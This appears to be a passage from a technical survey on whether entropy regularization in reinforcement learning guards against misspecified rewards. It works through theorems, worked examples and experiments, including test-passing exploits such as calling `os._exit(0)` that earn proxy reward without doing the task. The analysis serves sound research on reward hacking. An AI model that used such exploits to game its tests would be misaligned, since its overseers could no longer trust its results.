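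Shen proves a bound on the reward that an entropy-regularized policy can lose. One term in the bound is α times the logarithm of the ratio of possible responses to optimal ones. In a test with 100,000 actions, the entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal but not when optimal actions were rarer. The optimal responses are those that score highest under the training reward, so they may be exploits if that reward is misspecified. More exploits then make the term smaller, so an entropy bonus may reduce the training reward least in the tasks with the most exploits.

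*TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the noise builds up over a long response. If the bonus moves a total probability ε to invalid tokens at each step, the chance that a response of T tokens contains none of them is (1 − ε)^T. In experiments on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open language model, the damage grew with the permitted length. On Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, a coefficient of 0.0001 helped when responses could have 32 tokens but not when they could have 512. At 512 tokens, a coefficient of 0.01 cut accuracy by 64.1 points, from 64.12% to nearly zero. On competition mathematics, every coefficient tested hurt accuracy once the limit reached 4,096 tokens.

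Huang and colleagues measured accuracy rather than exploitation, but their formula suggests that noise could favour short exploits. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being invalid (ε = 0.001), a 1,000-token response avoids invalid tokens 37% of the time, and a 10-token response does so 99% of the time. If the honest solution needs 1,000 tokens and the exploit needs only 10, the noise multiplies the ratio of successful exploits to successful honest solutions by about 2.7.

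### When more entropy raises the true reward

The exploit rate falls at both steps of the worked example with one exploit, while the intended share rises and then falls. To find where the true reward turns, let b = 1/α, so that b grows as the entropy bonus shrinks. The formula for the policy gives log P(a) = b r(a) − log Z. The slope of log Z in b is the policy's average proxy reward, E[r], so

dP(a)/db = P(a) × (r(a) − E[r]).

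As α falls, an action becomes more likely if it scores above the policy's current average and less likely if it scores below it. Multiplying by the action's true reward u(a) and summing over actions gives

dE[u]/db = E[u r] − E[u] E[r] = Cov(u, r).

The derivative of the expected true reward with respect to 1/α is the covariance of the true and proxy rewards under the current policy. A small increase in α therefore raises the expected true reward exactly when this covariance is negative, meaning that the policy's actions with higher proxy reward tend to have lower true reward.

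In the worked example, suppose intended actions have a true reward of 1 and all others have 0. The expected true reward is then the probability that the policy takes an intended action, and the covariance is that probability times (1 − E[r]), where E[r] is the policy's average proxy reward. More entropy helps only when the covariance is negative, which in this simple setting means that E[r] is above 1, the proxy reward of the intended actions. E[r] is 1.47 at α = 0.1, 0.98 at α = 0.2 and 0.10 at α = 0.5, so more entropy helps at α = 0.1 and hurts at α = 0.5, while α = 0.2 is almost exactly at the peak of expected true reward.

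The true reward peaks at only 0.35, and at that point the policy uses the exploit 44% of the time. With 50 exploits, the true reward peaks at 0.04, when α = 0.41. The best α also depends on how much harm the exploit does. If the single exploit has a true reward of −1 instead of 0, the best α rises from 0.20 to about 0.29. The policy's use of the exploit then falls to 12%, but two-thirds of its attempts are useless.

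The covariance can change sign during training because different actions come to account for most of the variation in proxy reward. Under a nearly random policy, most of that variation is between useless actions and all others, which the proxy ranks correctly. Once useless actions are rare, most of it is between intended actions and exploits, which the proxy ranks in the wrong order. *Correlated Proxies* describes the same breakdown in a traffic simulation, where the policy that exploits the proxy makes cars stop indefinitely on on-ramps, something human drivers hardly ever do. The reversal is not inevitable. Karwowski and colleagues found that true reward dropped at high optimization pressure in 19.3% of their simulated runs.

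In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) use the covariance to tune Soft Best-of-n, which samples n responses from a language model and picks one with probability proportional to exp(b × proxy reward). With a very high b, this becomes ordinary best-of-n, which always picks the response with the highest proxy reward. In a synthetic test, the proxy matched the true reward except among its highest-scored responses, where the true reward fell as the proxy rose. Even when this mismatch affected only the top 5% of 60,000 responses, the best b gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. The candidates come from a language model, so choosing among them more randomly doesn't introduce the gibberish that an entropy bonus over all possible strings would.

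Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that, for any bounded, non-negative true reward, the expected true reward either moves in one direction as b rises or changes direction exactly once. This is too general. Suppose 10^12 responses have proxy reward 0 and true reward 0, 10^10 have proxy reward 1 and true reward 1, 10^6 have proxy reward 2 and true reward 0, and one has proxy reward 3 and true reward 1. As α falls, the expected true reward rises to 83% near α = 0.145, drops to 17% near α = 0.087 and then climbs towards 100%. The theorem's conclusion holds if the true reward rises and then falls as the proxy reward increases, which may be common. But in general, a drop in expected true reward does not prove that further optimization will only lower it.

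Finding the best α takes information that the entropy bonus doesn't provide. Khalaf and colleagues' tuning method needs true-reward scores for a sample of responses. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) similarly concludes that a higher temperature slows the shift of probability towards inputs where the proxy is wrong, but isn't guaranteed to stop or reverse it without a signal correlated with the proxy's errors.

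Dymetman's identity also shows that the Boltzmann policy has the most entropy of all policies with the same average proxy reward. It does not necessarily earn more true reward than the others. At α = 0.2, it has a proxy reward of 0.98 and a true reward of 0.35. A policy that used only intended actions would have a proxy reward and a true reward of 1. A policy that used the exploit 65% of the time and took useless actions the rest of the time would also have a proxy reward of 0.98, but a true reward of 0. Whether the entropy bonus leads to more true reward than another method with the same proxy reward therefore depends on which policy that method would have found.

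### Over several steps, the policy counts continuations

In problems with more than one step, "Boltzmann policy" can mean two different policies, both defined in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023). The Boltzmann-rational policy weights each action by exp(Q*(s, a)/α), where Q* is the total reward that would follow if the agent acted optimally afterwards. The maximum-entropy policy replaces Q* with the soft Q-value, which also includes the entropy of later choices. The two policies are the same when there is only one step, but only the maximum-entropy policy maximizes reward plus entropy over a whole episode.

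At the maximum-entropy optimum, the soft value of a state is

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α).

Suppose each action has a certain outcome, as in text generation, where choosing a token simply adds it to the text. Without discounting, substituting this formula into itself one step at a time gives

exp(V(s)/α) = Σ exp(R/α)

where the sum runs over every complete path from s and R is the total reward on that path. The policy gives each path a probability proportional to exp(R/α). The odds formula therefore applies to paths, with N_E and N_G counting whole sequences of actions, and a first action gains probability when more high-reward paths begin with it. When outcomes are uncertain, the soft Q-value averages over them, and this simple count of paths no longer holds.

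*A Theoretical Connection Between Statistical Physics and Reinforcement Learning* (Rahme and Adams, 2019) illustrates the effect with a small decision tree. The agent first chooses among three actions. The first leads to two endings worth 1, the second to one ending worth 1, and the third to one ending worth 0. As α grows without limit, the paper's path-based policy chooses these actions with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, while the Boltzmann-rational policy chooses each with probability 1/3. As α approaches zero, the probabilities become 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for the path-based policy and 1/2, 1/2 and 0 for the Boltzmann-rational policy.

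Suppose one action leads to 30 ways of cheating a pass-or-fail test and another leads to 10 honest ways of passing it. The maximum-entropy policy chooses the first action three times as often as the second, however small α is, as long as it isn't zero. This is because it favours the action with more options when the rewards are equal. The Boltzmann-rational policy would choose the two actions equally often.

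As with the two doors, a large enough difference in the number of continuations can outweigh a difference in reward. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example with continuous actions from −1 to 1. Half of the first actions lead to a good state and half to a bad one. In the good state, actions in the tenth of the range nearest zero earn 1 and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. To maximize reward, an agent should choose the good state and then an action close enough to zero to earn 1.

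Here the width of a range of actions replaces the count of actions. The bad state allows a range ten times as wide as the rewarded range in the good state, and its reward is 2 lower, so the odds of choosing it are about 10 × exp(−2/α), ignoring discounting. The bad state is therefore the more likely choice when α is above 0.87. At α = 1, the value that Zhang and colleagues used, the ideal maximum-entropy policy chooses it about 58% of the time. In this test, soft actor-critic's policy was a bell curve over actions, and the algorithm centred that curve in the middle of the wrong half. PPO, which leaves future entropy out of its returns, learned to choose the good state.

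The reward in that example was correct, so the agent was not exploiting an error. But an exploit such as `os._exit(0)` is forgiving in the same way as the bad state, because almost any code can follow the call without changing the reward. If the exploit earns the same proxy reward as a repair, the maximum-entropy policy is more likely to choose it than the repair at every positive α. If it earns less, a large enough α can still make it more likely.

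## Is a maximum-entropy policy provably robust to reward errors?

Several theorems prove that entropy regularization protects a policy against some reward errors. They model these errors as the work of a hypothetical adversary who sees the policy and then alters the reward, within limits, to hurt it. This is the most precise version of the hedging argument, and it doesn't require knowing in advance which actions are exploits. The theorems cover errors that overrate some actions and underrate others, but when an exploit simply earns reward it shouldn't, they don't guarantee the level of performance usually attributed to them.

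### An adversary who rewrites the reward

Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, take their intuition from rock-paper-scissors. A player who always picks rock loses to any opponent who notices, whereas a random player is harder to beat. They proved a version of this for maximum-entropy RL. With α = 1 and a single choice, every policy π satisfies

expected reward + H(π) = min over q of the expected value of r(a) − log q(a)

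where q can be any probability distribution over the actions. The adversary chooses q, which determines the altered reward r(a) − log q(a).

Their example has two actions worth 2 and 1. A policy that always takes the first action has no entropy, and the adversary can hold it to a reward of 2 by putting all of q on that action. The Boltzmann policy takes the first action 73% of the time. The adversary's best reply is to set q to the same probabilities, which makes both actions worth 2.31, so the Boltzmann policy has the better worst case. Even this best reply raises both rewards. The adversary can't lower any reward, because the −log q it adds is never negative.

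*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) extended the result to any convex regularizer on a policy, so the protection isn't specific to entropy. The adversary can choose any reward function but incurs a penalty for departing from the original. For soft actor-critic, the penalty depends on the average over actions of exp((r − r′)/α), where r is the original reward and r′ is the altered one. It rises steeply when the adversary lowers one action's reward by much more than α.

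### The proof for one step

Write Δ(a) for the proxy reward of an action minus its true reward, so that Δ is positive where the proxy overrates an action. Now imagine that Δ were itself the reward, and let C(Δ) be the most that any policy could score on it after paying the KL penalty for leaving the uniform policy:

C(Δ) = max over P of [ Σ P(a) Δ(a) − α KL(P ‖ uniform) ] = α log [ (1/n) Σ exp(Δ(a)/α) ].

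C is the convex conjugate of the penalty. The right-hand side is α log Z from the derivation of the Boltzmann policy, with Δ in place of the reward and the constant α log n subtracted.

Since C(Δ) is the maximum over all policies, no single policy can exceed it. For any policy P, then, Σ P(a) Δ(a) is at most α KL(P ‖ uniform) + C(Δ). The expected true reward is the expected proxy reward minus Σ P(a) Δ(a), so

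true reward ≥ proxy reward − α KL(P ‖ uniform) − C(Δ).

This holds for any policy and any errors. The first two terms on the right are the training objective. If C(Δ) is zero or less, the true reward is therefore at least as high as the training objective. The robust set is the collection of reward functions whose errors meet this condition, which is the same as

(1/n) Σ exp(Δ(a)/α) ≤ 1.

An adversary restricted to this set can lower the true reward to exactly the training objective by choosing Δ(a) = α log [nP(a)], so maximizing reward under the KL penalty is the same as maximizing the worst-case reward over the robust set. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* proves this result for multi-step tasks, where the condition must hold in every state, and for any reference policy, whose probabilities replace the 1/n.

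The worst-case error overrates the actions that the policy takes more often than a uniformly random policy would, and underrates the others. It makes all actions equally good when the policy is optimal for the regularized objective. In the two-action example, this version of the adversary lowers the first reward from 2 to 1.62 and raises the second from 1 to 1.62.

This tie weakens another of Husain and colleagues' results. They proved that a policy trained with the penalty is also optimal, in the ordinary sense, for the worst-case reward. But with an entropy bonus, every action ties under that reward, so every other policy is optimal too.

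### How large an overestimate does the policy hedge against?

Take ten actions and α = 0.1. The ten exponentials in the condition are all positive and can add up to at most 10, so each must be below 10. The overestimate at any one action must therefore be below

α log n = 0.1 × log 10 ≈ 0.23.

An exploit that passes a pass/fail test without doing the task has a false reward of 1, more than four times this limit. With ten actions, α would have to exceed 0.43 for the limit to reach 1. At that α, if only one of the ten actions is rewarded, the policy takes that action only about half the time.

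Even the limit of 0.23 overstates the protection, because the policy is protected only if the proxy also underrates the other nine actions. If the proxy overrates one action by 0.1, it must underrate each of the others by at least 0.02. This minimum underestimate rises to 0.12 for an overestimate of 0.2, and to 0.59 for an overestimate of 0.23.

Suppose instead that the proxy is right about the other nine actions. Each then contributes exp(0) = 1 to the sum, which leaves at most 1 for the overrated action, so its Δ can't be positive. An error that only overrates one action is outside the robust set, however small the error and however large α is.

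The same reasoning rules out many other errors. Since exp(x) is never less than 1 + x, the condition can hold only if the average of Δ over all actions is zero or negative. Every reward function in the robust set must therefore have an average reward over the actions at least as high as the proxy's. Increasing α loosens the condition towards this requirement but never beyond it. An exploit usually fails the requirement because the proxy over-rewards it without under-rewarding other behaviour enough to compensate.

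An example in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) shows what kind of error the set does contain. Actions range from −10 to 10, and the reward includes a penalty equal to the squared distance from a target action. The adversary moves the target and halves the penalty. If the target starts near the middle of the range and α = 1, the condition above allows the adversary to move it by up to about 1.44. Such errors are in the set only because the adversary halves the penalty, which raises the reward of every action far from the target. If the adversary moves a central target without halving the penalty, the average of Δ is the square of the distance moved. That is positive, so the error is outside the set at every α.

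More exploits also lower the limit. If the proxy overrates k actions by the same amount, that amount must be below α log(n/k). In the earlier example with 1,000 actions and α = 0.2, the limit is 1.38 for one exploit and 0.60 for 50.

### What remains of the guarantee outside the robust set

When C(Δ) is positive, the inequality above still gives a lower bound on the true reward. The bound is the training objective minus C(Δ). The table applies it to the earlier example of 1,000 actions, where the proxy overrates a single exploit by 1.5 and is right about the ten intended actions and the 989 useless ones.

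| α | Limit on one overestimate (α log n) | Training objective | Lower bound on true reward | Actual true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.007 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 1.38 | 0.29 | 0.084 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 3.45 | 0.04 | 0.030 | 0.07 |

At α = 0.1, the training objective would guarantee a true reward of at least 0.82 if the error were inside the robust set. The policy's true reward is 0.06. The valid lower bound is 0.007, which is below the 0.01 that a uniformly random policy would earn.

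At α = 0.5, the error is just outside the set, and would be inside if the true reward of every other action were 0.01 higher. Even then, the guaranteed true reward would be only 0.04, because the policy puts 91% of its probability on useless actions. The bound ranks the three values of α correctly, but calculating it requires knowing how much the proxy overrates the exploit.

Text has far more possible actions, which raises the limit and lowers the guarantee. With 10^500 possible responses and α = 0.001, the limit on a single overestimate is 1.15, so the guarantee can cover a false reward of 1. The proxy would need to underrate the other responses only by a tiny amount, because there are so many of them. But if a policy spreads its probability evenly over 10^100 good answers that each score 1, its KL divergence from uniform is log(10^400), or about 921, so the penalty is 0.92 and the guaranteed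 true reward is 0.08. Almost any policy that writes sensible text is so far from uniform that the theorem guarantees little about its true reward.

### Is the policy robust on its own training reward?

The two groups that studied the robust set most closely appear to disagree about it. In their 2021 paper, Eysenbach and Levine write that maximum-entropy RL is not robust with respect to the reward function it is trained on. At that point they are discussing changes to how the environment responds to actions, for which their theorem trains the policy on a more pessimistic reward. But their robust set for rewards has the same gap. In its simplest form, the condition is

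Σ exp(Δ(a)/α) ≤ 1

without the factor of 1/n. If the proxy is exactly right, every Δ is zero and the sum is n, so the proxy isn't in its own robust set.

They also found that increasing α shrinks this set, which they called somewhat surprising. But they show that a more random policy has a larger robust set for changes to the environment's dynamics, and they recommend a larger α for that purpose.

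*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* traces both puzzles to a constant, α log n. The version of the theorem with plain entropy guarantees a true reward of at least the expected proxy reward plus αH. That is more than the policy earns on the proxy, so the guarantee can't hold if the proxy is correct. Using the KL divergence from uniform instead subtracts α log n from the guarantee. The robust set then includes lower rewards, among them the original proxy, and it grows with α. Both versions still train the same policy.

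The choice of constant is freer than either paper suggests. Theorem 4.1 in Eysenbach and Levine's 2021 paper takes α = 1 and defines the robust set by

E_π [ Σ_t log Σ_a exp( r(s_t, a) − r̃(s_t, a) ) ] ≤ ε

where r̃ is the altered reward, with an integral in place of the inner sum for continuous actions. For any policy that gives every action some probability, the theorem asserts that for some positive ε the worst-case reward over this set equals the maximum-entropy objective. Taken literally, this can't be right. If there is only one action, its entropy is zero and the objective is just its reward, but an adversary with a positive ε can lower that reward by ε. The equality holds at ε = 0, and a positive ε lowers every policy's guarantee by the same amount.

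This slip doesn't change which policy is best, but it shows that the disagreement comes from different values of ε. In a one-step problem, ε = 0 gives the set that excludes the proxy, and ε = log n gives the set that includes it. A still larger ε would also include isolated exploits, but the guaranteed reward would be correspondingly lower. Saying that an exploit is inside or outside "the" robust set therefore means little without also giving the reward that the theorem guarantees for that set.

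The KL version seems the better guide to whether a larger α makes a policy more robust, since a set of rewards that leaves out the correct one isn't much use to a designer. But a larger set isn't automatically better. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* illustrates this with a grid world in which an agent gets +5 for collecting a pill and −1 for stepping in water. The heavily regularized agent withstands a stronger adversary, but the value of its objective is lower. Next to the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving towards it and raises the reward for moving towards the water, so the agent is hedging partly against the possibility that the water is better than the proxy indicates. Eysenbach and Levine similarly warn that a policy robust to everything may have to do nothing.

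### The guarantee depends on the policy

Theorem 4.1 limits the adversary's changes to the reward only on average over the states that the policy visits. The adversary can therefore make large changes in some states if it makes smaller ones in others, and it can choose those states after seeing what the policy does. Two policies trained with different values of α may therefore have guarantees against different errors. A real reward error is fixed before training starts, and it may be inside the robust set of one policy and outside that of another. Eysenbach and Levine avoid this in their worked examples by using a smaller set, in which the limit applies separately in every state.

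Their experiments on reward errors are weaker evidence than they appear. In the 2021 paper, they trained soft actor-critic and a method without an entropy term on four simulated control tasks. Both earned high rewards, but only soft actor-critic did well under the worst-case reward in the robust set. That worst-case reward is r − log π(a|s), which averages to the expected reward plus the entropy. The test therefore shows that an algorithm trained for reward plus entropy gets more of that sum than one trained without the entropy term. It doesn't include the kind of error a designer might make. The 2019 paper's test, on ten small problems with five actions each, also drew its worst-case rewards from the theorem's robust set.

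An experiment in the appendix of the 2021 paper is closer to what a designer would need. The method starts with five possible reward functions and searches for a training reward whose robust set contains all five. Maximum-entropy training on that reward then has a guarantee against all five. Over ten problems with five actions each, this method achieved 91% of the best possible worst-case reward, compared with 60% for a uniformly random policy and 56% for a policy that was optimal for the lowest of the five rewards at each action.

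This method could protect against an exploit only if someone had already listed a reward function that gives the exploit a low score. The training reward would then have to be conservative enough to account for that function. Much of the protection would come from changing the proxy reward, which an entropy bonus alone doesn't do.

### Low average error can still lead to a bad policy

A reward model learned from data can have a low average error on the data distribution, as measured on a test set, while a policy trained on it has high regret, meaning that it earns much less true reward than the best policy would. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) calls this an error-regret mismatch and studies when it occurs. The main cause is that training moves the policy towards behaviour that was rare in the data.

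Fluri and colleagues proved that a sufficiently low expected error in the learned reward guarantees low regret, even in the worst case. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions under which regret can still be high. They found similar problems under the kinds of policy regularization commonly used in RLHF. This regularization is usually a KL penalty towards the starting model, so the result doesn't by itself show what happens with an entropy bonus.

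The example with one exploit among 1,000 actions shows that an entropy bonus has the same weakness. If the test data cover all actions equally, the proxy's average error is 1.5/1,000, or 0.0015. Yet at α = 0.1 the policy uses the exploit 94% of the time, and its regret is 0.94 out of a possible 1. Even with the best choice of α, the regret is 0.65. If the exploit made up one in a million of the test examples, the measured error would be a thousand times smaller, but the trained policy would be the same.

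This doesn't contradict the robustness theorems, because they depend on a different average. A test set measures the average error, while the robust set limits the average of exp(Δ/α), which gives far more weight to large errors. At α = 0.1, the single exploit raises that average to about 3,270, but the limit is 1. Under a KL penalty, the reference policy's probabilities weight the average, which can be infinite if the errors have a heavy enough tail. To apply the theorems, a designer would need to know how large the proxy's worst overestimates are and how common they are among all possible actions. A low average error on a test set gives little information about either, especially if the data rarely include the exploits.

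## What happens to true reward as entropy is varied in small environments and control tasks?

In small simulated environments, researchers can write down both the proxy and the true reward, compute a policy for each α and measure how much true reward it earns. Karwowski and colleagues did this for thousands of proxies, and in about a fifth of cases a policy with some entropy earned more true reward than one with almost none. Most experiments on simulated vehicles and robots instead use a correct reward, and in that setting entropy can make an agent fail at tasks that need precise actions.

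### True reward peaked at a higher α in a fifth of cases

Karwowski and colleagues used four kinds of environment:

- Gridworld is a square grid of up to 14 × 14 cells in which the agent moves one cell or waits. Two opposite corners end the episode.
- Cliff is a grid with a cliff along the bottom row. Any move next to the cliff has a 50% chance of sending the agent over it.
- RandomMDP has up to 512 states, and random numbers set the chance that an action leads from one state to another.
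- TreeMDP is a branching tree. Half of its endpoints end the episode, and the other half return the agent to the start.

For each environment, they drew two random reward functions, R₀ and R₁, and set a random share of the values to zero. R₀ served as the true reward, and the proxies were mixtures of the two:

R_t = (1 − t) R₀ + t R₁

Each run used ten proxies with t between 0 and 1. A small t gives a proxy close to the true reward, while at t = 1 the proxy is an independent draw.

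For every proxy, they computed both the maximum-entropy policy and the Boltzmann-rational policy, which ignores the entropy of later choices, at 27 values of α from about 4.6 down to 0.01. They used value iteration, which calculates a policy from a full description of the environment, so the agent never has to discover anything. The experiment therefore can't show whether entropy helps agents find exploits.

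To measure the damage from optimizing too hard, they rescaled true reward so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. The normalised drop height is the highest true reward at any α minus the true reward with no entropy bonus, for which α = 0.01 stands in. (The paper's formula has the two terms the other way round, but it counts drops as positive.)

The drop height was above zero in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Judging by the paper's breakdown, this total counts each proxy twice, once for each type of policy, so there were about 15,200 different proxies. The two types had similar rates of drops, so the maximum-entropy policy's preference for states with many options seems to have mattered little here.

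For 19.3% of the proxies, at least one entropy weight α above 0.01 gave more true reward than α = 0.01. For the other 80.7%, every larger α gave the same true reward or less, even though nearly all the proxies were wrong to some degree.

The 19.3% figure depends on the mix of good and bad proxies that the researchers chose, and it counts any drop, however small, so it does not estimate how often entropy would help in practice. It would also include a case where true reward falls from the start and the most random policy tested is the best. The errors in these proxies are random numbers spread over many states, whereas an exploit such as `os._exit(0)` is a single large error.

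### A small change in the proxy can send the policy to a different corner

Karwowski and colleagues explain the drops with geometry. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point. The points for all policies form a polytope, a shape with flat sides, whose corners are policies that never randomize. A policy's expected total reward is found by multiplying each frequency by the reward for that state and action and adding the results, so for any given reward function, it rises fastest in one fixed direction.

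A large α keeps the policy well inside the polytope. As α falls, the policy moves roughly in the direction in which the proxy rises fastest. If that direction is less than 90° from the true reward's, both rewards rise at first. When the policy reaches a side of the polytope, it has to turn, and the new direction still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward. Each later turn may also lead to a direction that lowers the true reward, and the proxy rises less per unit of distance as the policy continues.

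The simplest example is one choice among three actions, for which the polytope is a triangle. The intended action has a true reward of 1, and the other two, an exploit and a useless action, have 0. The proxy reward is 1 for the intended action and 0 for the useless one. The table shows how often the Boltzmann policy takes the intended action when the exploit's proxy reward is 1.1 and when it is 0.9.

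| α | Intended share, exploit scores 1.1 | Intended share, exploit scores 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 73% |
| Near 0 | 0% | 100% |

The first proxy is at an angle of 65° to the true reward and the second at 55°. The deterministic policy that maximizes the proxy switches from the intended action to the exploit at exactly 60°, so without entropy regularization, the policy always exploits under the first proxy and never does under the second. At α = 0.5, the two proxies lead to similar policies. The best α is about 0.48 for the first proxy, while any entropy regularization lowers true reward for the second. The proxies differ by only 0.2 on one action, so a designer might easily not know which kind they have.

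The measurements fit this account loosely. In a follow-up on random environments, the average drop was close to zero for nearly correct proxies and rose to about 0.03 for proxies at a right angle to the true reward. These averages are low partly because they include the cases without a drop. The peak in true reward also came earlier for worse proxies. On the fitted line, the peak is at α = 0.01 for a nearly correct proxy and about 0.19 for one at a right angle, but the angle explained only 12% of the variation.

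Agents that gave more weight to future rewards had slightly larger drops. The fitted average drop rose from 0.003 for an agent that ignores future rewards to 0.010 for one that counts them fully. The number of states made no clear difference.

### Stopping early avoids the drop but often costs more than it saves

The geometry leads to a rule for when to stop optimizing, provided the designer knows an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. A step can't lower any reward within θ of the proxy as long as the step's own direction is within 90° − θ of the proxy's direction. The cosine of that second angle is the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance, divided by the length of the proxy's reward vector. Since cos(90° − θ) = sin θ, the rule is to stop at policy π_i when

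[J_proxy(π_{i+1}) − J_proxy(π_i)] / ‖η_{i+1} − η_i‖ < sin θ × ‖R_proxy‖

where η is the point that represents a policy, and R_proxy is the proxy's reward vector after removing the parts that can't affect how it ranks policies. Karwowski and colleagues proved that, if the gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking, this stopping point has the best worst-case true reward of any point on the path.

In the triangle example with the exploit at 1.1, stopping early on the steepest path is a better way to optimize less than adding entropy. The steepest path from the uniform policy reaches a side when the probability of the useless action falls to zero. At that point, the policy takes the intended action 48% of the time and the exploit 52%. The stopping rule ends the path here because the next stretch leads towards the exploit. The Boltzmann policy takes the intended action at most 42% of the time,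 whatever the value of α, and only 40% of the time at the same proxy reward of 1.05.

With the exploit at 0.9, the rule stops the policy at the same side, where it takes the intended action 53% of the time. Continuing would have raised that to 100% and increased the true reward, but the rule has to stop because some other reward within 55° of the proxy would fall.

This loss was large in the experiments too. Karwowski and colleagues traced the path by lowering α, so in practice the rule chose an α. With the correct angle, the rule prevented every drop in true reward. But the average loss of true reward ranged from about 10% in RandomMDP, where the median loss was close to zero, to about 44% in Cliff.

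Even among the cases with a drop, stopping early often lost more than it saved. In the line fitted to these cases, stopping early breaks even when the drop is about 0.21 of the full range, and most drops were smaller. The paper therefore recommends the rule when avoiding a drop is essential. It also derives a penalty on visit frequencies, rather than on randomness, that gives the best worst case over all policies, not just those on one path.

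An entropy bonus with a fixed α has the same trade-off without the guarantee. An α large enough to protect against the worst proxies will lose true reward on the better ones.

### When the reward is correct, entropy can only lower the best attainable score

If the proxy equals the true reward, a fully optimized policy can never gain true reward from a larger α. Suppose policy 1 is best at α₁ and policy 2 is best at a larger α₂. Writing J for total reward and H for total entropy, this means

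J₁ + α₁H₁ ≥ J₂ + α₁H₂ and J₂ + α₂H₂ ≥ J₁ + α₂H₁.

Adding the two inequalities gives H₂ ≥ H₁, and the first inequality then gives J₁ ≥ J₂. Entropy can't improve the policy that perfect training would end at, though it can still help training reach a good policy.

Zhang and colleagues found that the loss can be severe in control tasks. They compared soft actor-critic with PPO, run without an entropy bonus, on six simulated tasks. PPO did better at steering a fast car along a curved track, flying a four-rotor drone along a line and controlling a four-legged robot. Soft actor-critic did better at balancing a two-link arm, going around a wall and making a one-legged robot hop. Soft actor-critic learned to fly the drone quickly with a simplified model, but always failed when it had to set the speed of each rotor separately.

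The two algorithms differ in many ways besides entropy, so Zhang and colleagues also looked for the cause within soft actor-critic. They trained a second critic on the same data but left future entropy out of its estimates, then compared the two critics at critical moments, such as when the car was about to leave the track.

At that moment, only a narrow range of steering and braking will bring the car back. Once the car is well off the track, most actions are about equally bad, as in the bad state of the paper's simpler example. The entropy bonus there was large, so the ordinary soft critic overrated actions that took the car further off course. The second critic rated the narrow range of corrective actions highest. The agent's data therefore contained the information it needed, but the entropy term outweighed it.

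SAC-AdaEnt, a variant built to test this explanation, compares the two critics' ratings of a sample of actions in each state. If the ratings differ too much, the actor learns from the critic without future entropy. The table gives average scores, where higher is better.

| Method | Car | Drone | Hopping robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, α = 0.2 | −2,004 | −475 | 3,484 |
| Soft actor-critic, automatic α | −1,552 | −667 | 2,572 |
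| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 | −248 | 3,285 |

The variant performed better on both tasks at which soft actor-critic had been failing and kept most of its score on the hopping robot. The improvement is clearer for the drone than for the car, because the car scores varied so much between runs that their ranges overlap. Automatically tuning α improved performance on the car task but reduced it on the other two. It applies one α to every state, whereas these tasks need precision in some states and can tolerate randomness in others.

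Zhang and colleagues also proved that the problem can arise in any environment with continuous actions. They insert an extra state before each possible next state. There, one range of actions leads to the original next state, and another ends the episode with a chosen reward. By adjusting the widths of the ranges and the final reward, they can set the extra state's soft value to any level without changing the best ordinary policy. Doing this everywhere can make the maximum-entropy policy match the worst policy in the original environment. The proof shows that the damage has no general limit, but not how often it occurs in practice.

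The wall task shows the opposite effect. The agent earns reward for getting closer to a goal behind a wall, so at first it is rewarded for moving up to the wall. PPO's actions became less random as it settled in front of the wall, while soft actor-critic kept enough randomness to find the way around. The reward was correct in this task, so finding a higher-scoring behaviour was a success. With a faulty reward, the same exploration could take an agent from intended behaviour with a modest score to a higher-scoring exploit.

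These results suggest that the effect of entropy on exploitation in control tasks depends on whether the exploit or the intended behaviour needs more precision. As with `os._exit(0)`, entropy can favour an exploit that tolerates random actions. But an exploit that relies on exact timing in a physics simulator could become unattractive at a large α, just as staying on the track did. If the proxy score falls at a higher α, the agent may have given up either a precise exploit or a precise intended behaviour, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

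### Experiments with exploitable rewards have not isolated α

No published control study appears to have trained the same algorithm on an exploitable reward at several values of α and reported the true reward. The closest experiments either use small grids or include soft actor-critic only as a baseline.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) tested agents on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Between one and four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. One agent used Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action, and usually took the action with the highest value. Another also used Q-learning but chose actions with Boltzmann probabilities at a single temperature.

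With one goal tile, the average true reward per step was 0.009 for the first agent and 0.035 for the Boltzmann agent. With four goal tiles, the averages were 0.009 and 0.111. The Boltzmann agent did better in both cases but still spent most of its time on the corrupt tile. Moving at random would have earned more than either agent, roughly 0.1 with one goal tile and 0.18 with four.

The same paper tested a different kind of randomness, called quantilisation. The agent explores the grid, picks a random tile whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. Depending on the threshold, it earned between 0.05 and 0.38 with one goal tile and between 0.67 and 0.77 with four.

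The advantage of quantilisation comes from randomizing over destinations instead of actions. If many actions lead to the corrupt tile and only one leads to a good tile, a Boltzmann agent will mostly end up on the corrupt tile, because the Boltzmann formula counts each action separately. An agent that chooses randomly between the two tiles will end up on the corrupt one half the time, but only because the designers chose to count each tile once.

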